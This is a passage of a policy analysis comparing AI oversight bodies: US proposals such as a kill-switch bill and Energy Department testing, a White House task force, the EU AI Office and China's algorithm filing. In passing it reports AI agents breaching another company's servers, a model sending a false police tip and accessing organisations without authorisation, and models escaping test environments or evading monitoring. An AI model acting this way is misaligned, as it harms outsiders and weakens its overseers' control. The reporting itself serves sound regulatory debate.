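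A dedicated agency would not have to fit AI around a main job such as protecting investors or responding to wildfires. It could hire technical staff for the long term and learn from each filing, as McKernon and colleagues wanted. It would have a large gap in government expertise to fill. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the FCC, calling the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" at a conference in February.

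The main drawback is delay. Thomas calls a new independent agency the hardest option to get through Congress and thinks it could take years to set up. Legislators would first have to settle many design questions. In *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission or a single director should lead the agency, how it could survive a change of president, how to prevent capture, and how recent Supreme Court decisions should affect its design. One of these decisions, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, entitles people to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties against them for fraud, so a new agency might have to go to court for its largest fines.

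A public agency could escape some of the limits on ordinary government offices. Federal bank regulators already pay more than the normal civil-service scale, and some of them are funded by fees from banks. New York will charge developers the full cost of its AI office. Thomas argues, however, that Congress has never given a direct regulator all the freedoms it gives self-regulatory organisations. These examples also fall well short of $1 million salaries, though some engineers would presumably accept less money for a job with real authority.

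An agency that supervised only frontier developers would depend on the same few companies as an industry-funded body, and it might avoid a fight that could damage the only industry it regulates. Ramzanali and Lenhart's wider agency would oversee many more companies, so any one of them would find it harder to influence. But it would lose the advantage of a single mission, and the frontier register might become a small part of an agency busy with privacy and competition cases.

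### Who opposes a national regulator

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Trump and several of his allies in Congress have said they do not want to constrain the industry. Their stated reason is that China might take the lead. David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, had made a similar argument in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. He blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

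Competition with China is a serious objection to a review that delays only American models. Hassabis would therefore apply the rules to every frontier model, from any country. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the supervising agency could keep a registry of those that had passed publicly funded tests, and businesses would be allowed to use only models on the list. Thomas concedes that a determined individual would still get round the rules, but businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

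Sacks also warns of an AI cartel and says that a company worried about the pace of development should slow down on its own. With so much money already invested, none is likely to do so while its rivals continue. His cartel warning is more persuasive when applied to who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, is not against regulation as such, but he does not think "a small group of AI companies" should set the rules for everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders opposes voluntary industry standards because he wants binding international rules.

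Gesmer Updegrove's *Democrats Take Congress* (2026) points out that the Democrats' victory in November does not remove the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. His agency would supervise any new body that Congress placed under it. A bill for either kind of regulator would face the same risk of a veto as the FRONTIER Act, and Thomas's route around Congress needs Trump to sponsor it.

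## Security departments: Homeland Security, Energy and the intelligence director

Some legislators and officials want the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy and the intelligence agencies to take the lead on dangerous AI capabilities, because these agencies already have secure facilities and cleared staff. A new industry-funded body or civilian agency would have to build such facilities and get its staff cleared before it could hold state secrets about frontier models.

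One bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security shut models down, and another would have the Department of Energy test them. Neither bill mentions a register, though Energy's testing programme would come close to creating one. The Director of National Intelligence has chaired a White House task force on AI since October 2026.

### Homeland Security and the kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have Homeland Security act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

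The bill applies only if the computing power used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The cost test gets weaker as computing gets cheaper. If a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. At half that price, it buys twice as many, so a developer could train a larger model and still spend less than $100 million.

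The revenue test is a bigger problem. California counts a developer's whole revenue, but this bill counts only revenue from the system. Read literally, the bill would not cover a model released in January 2027 until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. CISA could close this gap, since it would have to update both definitions by rule every year.

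CISA would have 90 days to write its first rules. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The milder steps would matter to a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

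Companies would have to report four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

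Only the second requires harm, and its thresholds are far below California's 50 people and $1 billion. But the theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report unless one of these things followed.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A company could take that long to detect an incident and still meet the bill's deadline, because the bill does not require prompt detection.

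Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the department could order the company to slow the system or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

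This procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic had when Commerce used export controls against it in June. But it may be too slow, because a tester's warning that a model could escape would not justify an order until something had happened. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow emergency orders against an imminent risk.

The department could demand documents and testimony, and inspect a company's sites to check that it had complied. It could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company that withheld a report for a year could therefore be fined up to $730 million. The department could impose these fines itself after a hearing, although *SEC v. Jarkesy* might give a company grounds to demand a jury trial.

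### Why the Hugging Face breach may not count

Broadband Breakfast says OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is "behind the bill", but gives reasons the bill might not cover it. The revenue test is another reason it might not.

| What the bill requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| The incident happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing | It began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to exploit weaknesses |
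| The company offers the system to others | The agents used a model that OpenAI had not released |
| The company earned $500 million from the system in the previous year | An unreleased model has no customers |

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could answer the first point by arguing that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and this argument does not address the unreleased model.

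The timing helps explain the mismatch. The draft that Lieu published is dated 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the breach eight days later, so the breach gave the sponsors a timely example but seems not to have shaped their definitions. California already had a law in force, but its officials said the breach fell short of the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

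There is good reason to exclude tests, since testers provoke deception and escape attempts on purpose and the resulting reports could overwhelm CISA. But Congress could end the exclusion once a system reaches a computer outside the test. Companies would then not have to report every successful provocation, and the rule would still cover the Hugging Face case.

CISA has already helped write a more suitable definition. In October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST in publishing voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance covers cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, and the guidance provides channels for sharing near-misses.

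### Energy and the duty to hand over the model

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted an independent oversight body, but two years later they chose the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part.

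The bill has no revenue threshold. It also counts anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system as a developer, so a small company that retrained a large open-weight model for sale would have the same duties as OpenAI. Those duties could begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run.

On request, a developer would have to give Energy whatever the programme needed, which could include:

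- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its training and architecture

McKernon and colleagues wanted a register to hold an outline of a model's architecture and data, whereas the Department of Energy could demand the model itself. With the weights, its staff could remove the safeguards through further training and see what the model does without them, which outsiders who can only send it questions cannot do. The department would also hold copies of developers' most valuable files, and a single breach could expose several developers at once.

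Nobody could release a covered system without taking part and giving Energy the material it asked for. The bill's text sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported instead that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria before release. Energy could still delay a release by asking for more material, because the bill sets no deadline for Energy's requests.

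The fine for refusing to take part, or for releasing a model anyway, would be at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act sets that sum as a maximum. A minimum makes sense against a company the size of Google, but within a week it could bankrupt a small company that retrained an open-weight model.

The bill also authorises no money. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* describes a failed 2024 proposal that would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, though that money was also meant for building AI.

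Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy collect evidence before Congress chose a permanent regulator, whereas California and New York chose their regulators first. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a lasting system of oversight to Congress, including whether it needed a new office or agency. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

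### What the national laboratories can test

The best reason for choosing Energy is its 17 national laboratories, which the bill does not mention. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons. If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, a weapons scientist with a clearance can check whether the description would work. An ordinary tester cannot, because American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it.

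Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency since 2024 to test whether its models reveal such information. This testing does not require a new law, but a law would extend it to developers that did not volunteer.

Other laboratories study biological threats and attacks on infrastructure. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands, to show that hackers could do physical damage. Staff with that experience could judge whether a model's plan for attacking the grid would work or only sounded plausible. Senator Maria Cantwell has argued that the laboratories, which have cyber, biodefence and nuclear experts, must lead testing of frontier models, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports.

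The laboratories have less of an advantage when the danger comes from the model itself. Detecting whether a model hides its abilities from testers takes knowledge of AI rather than weapons, and CAISI has worked more directly on that problem. The bill would also have Energy study threats to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, and a weapons laboratory is an odd choice for that work.

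The laboratories are not wholly independent of the developers either. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to supply a model for a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists who rely on a company's model for their own research may be slower to recommend that Congress restrict it.

### The intelligence director's task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who ran the SEC during Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

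No statute created the task force. It works under a charter that it adopted on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which started a 120-day period ending around 12 February 2027. Under the charter, the task force is to consider how the government could respond better to incidents "under existing authorities" (*Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*) and whether the law should require developers to report breaches and attempts to get round safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the effort.

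The task force therefore cannot itself require a filing, though its leaders have spoken as if it could. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The leaders then warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but two days later Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

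For now, any penalty would have to come from another agency. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But a late report to the task force breaks no federal law unless it also breaks a public promise that the FTC can enforce. The Justice Department's own AI task force, set up on 5 November, concentrates on foreign states, organised crime and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

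The membership may also discourage developers from being candid. Michael is designing the system through which they will warn the government, and the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ferguson's agency is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would help a prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next accident.

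Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton and the White House science director on 13 October to ask for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for CAISI to get the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also asked for CAISI, Energy and the national laboratories to have enough capacity to test those models independently, alongside qualified private testers.

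In effect, they asked the intelligence director to strengthen a civilian standards body. The need is large because, by their account, companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did something else unexpected.

A permanent register in Clayton's own office would also raise a legal problem. Intelligence agencies exist mainly to learn about foreigners, and their rules restrict what they may collect about "US persons", which include American companies. Congress could write an exception, but an intelligence office would then be keeping files on domestic businesses that had done nothing wrong.

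### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some test results have to stay secret, but developers' names, release dates and incident counts do not. A security department used to restricting whole files may withhold these too.

The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic filings from federal, state and local public-records laws. Homeland Security would have to report to Congress after each emergency order but, unlike California, would not have to publish even a yearly count of incidents.

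Secrecy can also make the rules harder to follow. Trump's order of 2 June had the NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA would use to decide which models count as frontier. Developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A secret benchmark may be tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, and it stops companies from training a model to score below the threshold. But a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine against a company that could not have known the rule covered it.

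CAISI's recent history suggests that publication can suffer when security agencies take a larger role. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) noted that the reported instruction came just after the June order expanded the security agencies' role. The timing does not prove a connection. In August, Khanna (2026) complained that the results were still not being published. Without them, outside researchers cannot check the tests or learn from them.

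States would also have trouble using classified findings. Homeland Security can arrange clearances for state officials, so a California official might be allowed to read a finding that a model was dangerous, but the state's Attorney General could not present the evidence to a jury in open court.

How easily the American government can share information with allies depends on the subject. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to Khanna. Civilian institutes can run such tests together fairly easily, but American law allows the government to share nuclear weapon information only with countries that have a special agreement. In August a group of senators asked for a clear public framework in place of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions", partly to give allies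 confidence in American AI (Senator Warner's office (2026)).

A security agency may also have its own use for what it learns. If a developer reports that its model has found a flaw in widely used software, a civilian administrator will want the flaw repaired at once. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, may want to keep the flaw secret long enough to use it. The government has a procedure for settling such disputes, but most of the resulting decisions are classified.

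## The European Union: the Commission's AI Office

The European Union requires developers to report their most powerful models to the European Commission, in some cases before they finish training them. The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, has set up an AI Office for this work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models and take a model off the European market.

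### Why general-purpose models went to Brussels

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021. That draft regulated AI by its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. It left most enforcement to national authorities, coordinated by an AI Board. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the bill, and they added rules for the models behind such products.

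They also debated who should enforce the Act. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on it, wanted to replace the board with an AI Office that had its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook* describes the proposed office as a little short of a full EU agency, independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council. It would mostly have supported national authorities, and could also have settled disputes over which of them should handle a case. Conservative members of the Parliament had previously objected to the cost of an AI agency, and some member states had also resisted the idea.

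The AI Office in the Act adopted in 2024 is part of the Commission. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act's preamble justifies this central enforcement as the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. The argument is strong for frontier models, because a handful of companies offer the same models across the EU, and 27 national authorities would have had to compete for the same few specialists to examine them. A national authority is better placed to visit an employer that uses a hiring tool, and it already knows the country's labour law.

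### What developers file

The EU's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so it can cover a small company with a large model. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, according to its answers to common questions. New York's office has no such power, and the FRONTIER Act would let its Under Secretary raise the American threshold but not lower it.

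The European Commission's *Article 52*, from its online edition of the Act, sets out the filing procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the part of the preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. Article 52 requires little in the notification beyond the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

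The developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps the classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools, so this power could cover models like o1-mini. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

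Article 52, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category and keep it up to date, leaving out trade secrets. The list would be a public register of models by name, which no US state has. It is unclear whether the Commission has published it yet.

The other documents contain much more. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation covers much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register, including the model's architecture, training data and compute, but the developer only has to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack.

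A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter promise the AI Office two main documents: a framework that explains how the company assesses and limits risk, and a report that applies the framework to a particular model before its release. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the Commission, though Meta refused when it came out. A company that does not sign must show some other way of complying.

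The EU's public database of high-risk systems is a separate register, organised by what a system is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to register it there, whichever model it runs on. If a developer decides its system falls in a high-risk area but poses no significant risk, it must still register the system, though amendments in 2026 shortened the form. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and no system legally counts as high-risk until they apply, according to a Council of the EU presentation.

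### From a question to a ban

The Commission's powers come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance | The request must give a purpose, a legal basis and a deadline |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with its own staff or outside experts | The documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
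| Corrective measures | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate, and an order to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

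The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of the first three steps. If, during talks about corrective measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the main rules, withholding documents, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

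Evaluations may give officials more insight than any American register does. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the developer can't learn the tests.

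The same regulation lets the Commission block a model temporarily when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. However, the Act's own articles on general-purpose models don't mention temporary orders, so a company that received one could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

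### The first requests

The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year after they took effect in August 2025. Instead, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. The office still calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice", and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

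The office first used those powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent its first formal requests, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company. A developer may ignore a simple request about an AI system, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But under Article 91 it must answer a request about a general-purpose model, and it can be fined if it does not.

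One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or taken part in the dialogues.

Outsiders could see that summaries were missing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and found another 20 missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, though it may not need a second one if Sol is built on Luna. Nobody outside the Commission can check the confidential safety documents in this way.

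In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke publicly about the safety requests sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

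Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before then, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that developers must also deal with systemic risks from a model's development, but that duty may not apply if the model falls outside the Act. In that case, a developer's most dangerous experiments could remain outside the Act until it puts the model on the market.

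The AI Office can learn about developers' failures from sources other than the developers themselves. Employees and contractors can send it anonymous reports through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer. Members of the public also have a complaints form, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

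Nothing public suggests that the Commission has opened proceedings for a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves it complies could hurt more than a fine.

### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. By comparison, California's governor requested two positions for the emergency agency that receives that state's filings. But the AI safety unit has to assess developers'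 safety documents, follow up incidents and organise evaluations, and cybersecurity is only part of that work.

The Commission outsources some of this work. It has invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including one contract for testing AI agents. McKernon and colleagues warn against this kind of outsourcing. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts.

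A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and national authorities. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk, and the Commission can then evaluate the model or designate it as posing such a risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Individual members can carry out evaluations. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

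When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider whether that person or firm shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to the choice. The Commission only has to take past contracts into account, so it can still appoint an evaluator who has worked with developers if it is satisfied that the evaluator is independent. Even so, these rules could exclude many of the most experienced testers.

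### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in late July 2026. It did not change the Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models, but it made the AI Office responsible for many more of the systems that companies build with them.

The office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company, or another company in its group, made the underlying model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Commission's *Article 75* leaves several kinds of system built on a company's own model with national authorities:

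- AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices
- AI used to run critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions
- AI used in the administration of justice

The AI Office is responsible for Grok, for example, on both grounds, because the same corporate group makes the model and the chatbot, and the chatbot is part of X, a very large platform. In January the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexual images under a different law, the Digital Services Act. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans systems that make such images without consent, so the AI Office can enforce that ban against Grok.

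The office has the powers of a national market regulator over these systems, including the power to carry out on-site inspections. Developers of high-risk systems under its supervision will report serious incidents to the office, which must pass the information to the national authority where the developer or its representative is based.

Member states and the Parliament worried about how the office would use its wider powers. An early Council draft required the office to open a case whenever it had reasonable suspicion, but a later one made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*. The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to act against AI on large platforms if the Commission did not. Under the final text, national authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why,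 so an authority that saw a dangerous system could wait four months for a refusal.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls for adequate funding and enough permanent technical experts for the AI Office's larger job. It leaves the amount of funding to the EU's budget negotiations, so the same staff may have to supervise both consumer chatbots and frontier models.

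### A regulator with other interests

The main objection to giving this job to the Commission is that it is a political body. Its leaders set policy for the whole EU, and they want Europe to build and use more AI. Its GenAI4EU programme has committed nearly €700 million to generative AI, and the Commission promises to apply the Act in an "innovation friendly" way. Virkkunen is responsible for both European technological independence and the office that investigates European companies' American rivals. American companies might suspect that she would be harder on them than on European ones, and European citizens might fear that she would be too easy on both.

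The Commission also negotiates trade for all the member states. In September 2025, the press reported that it had delayed an antitrust fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected during tariff talks with the United States. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. This suggests that trade can affect when the Commission imposes a penalty. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the EU's law on digital markets.

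An independent agency would have been further from these pressures, but giving it the necessary powers would have been harder. EU courts limit how much discretion legislators can hand to an agency, and deciding whether a model's risks justify a ban takes a lot of judgement. The Commission already has the authority to make such decisions and long experience of investigating large technology companies and defending its fines in court. A national regulator could have the legal power but would struggle to match the Commission's staff or its influence over developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

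Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, however, and the US government can interfere, as it did when the EU lost access to Mythos in June 2026. The Commission can now demand access to a model, but Washington might forbid a developer to hand over model weights that Brussels has ordered it to provide. The developer would then have to break one government's rules, leave the European market or persuade one side to give way. The Commission's trade negotiators could help settle such a dispute, but they might trade away some of the AI Office's access.

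## China: the internet content regulator

China has required companies to file information about their algorithms since March 2022, more than three years before the EU's duty to notify the Commission took effect. The filings go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises what people can read, watch and post online. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Like the European Commission, the CAC has interests besides AI safety, mainly control over information, which affects who has to file and what officials test.

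### Why a content regulator got the job

The filing system began with algorithms that choose what people see, such as those behind news feeds and video apps. Officials proposed it in 2021, and binding rules followed in 2022. The CAC already policed online content, so supervising the software that ranks that content expanded its role only slightly. By the time chatbots arrived, the CAC had a filing portal, standard forms and staff who knew the procedure.

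*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the system to scaffolding that officials can keep building on. The CAC extended it to AI-generated images, video and voices in January 2023, and to generative AI services that August. The CAC again stressed filing when it drafted rules for AI companions that imitate people, and those rules took effect in July 2026.

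The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) make a chatbot's provider responsible as a producer of online content and require it to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They ban calls to overturn the socialist system, along with fake information, obscenity and ethnic hatred. An industry ministry might understand the engineering better, but it has less experience than the internet content regulator in judging whether text is subversive.

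The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and its website carries both names. It therefore has little political independence.

### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Both filing requirements apply to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". The rules don't define either phrase, but Pi and colleagues conclude that all public-facing AI services have to file.

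| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2022 | August 2023 |
| Who files | Providers of recommendation, ranking, search, dispatching and generative algorithms | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
| Where | The CAC's national online system | The CAC's provincial office, with the national CAC completing the filing |
| What they submit | Details of the company and product, data sources, model architecture and a security self-assessment | The same, plus user agreements, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions |
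| What officials do | Mainly check the documents | Consult the company and test the model |

The CAC provides a different self-assessment template for each type of algorithm that companies file. A company with a recommendation algorithm must address bias and manipulation, while a generative AI company must address national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies also report how many people use the product each month and how they protect children.

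The tests for generative AI filing follow a national standard. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and must cover 31 kinds of risk. It must also reject any training data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard is formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues say it serves as the benchmark for filing.

Provincial offices also run a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration, for apps that use a model someone else has already filed. This saves officials from examining the same model again for every app built on it.

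### When filing becomes approval

On paper, algorithm filing is ordinary registration. A company has ten working days after launching its service to file, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). If the documents are complete, officials must accept them within 30 working days. The 2023 rules refer to this procedure and also require a security assessment.

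Generative AI filing has nonetheless become a form of approval. Pi and colleagues explain that a company cannot legally launch without a filing number, which it gets only after repeated meetings and tests with the provincial office. They found no explicit legal basis for this stage. Neither set of rules lists a poor test result as a reason to refuse a complete filing, so a company whose filing stalls may struggle to find out which rule it has broken.

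In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A two-month wait is manageable for a company that plans ahead. But the CAC publishes only completed filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies failed or gave up, or how often officials demanded changes to a model.

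### What the register counts

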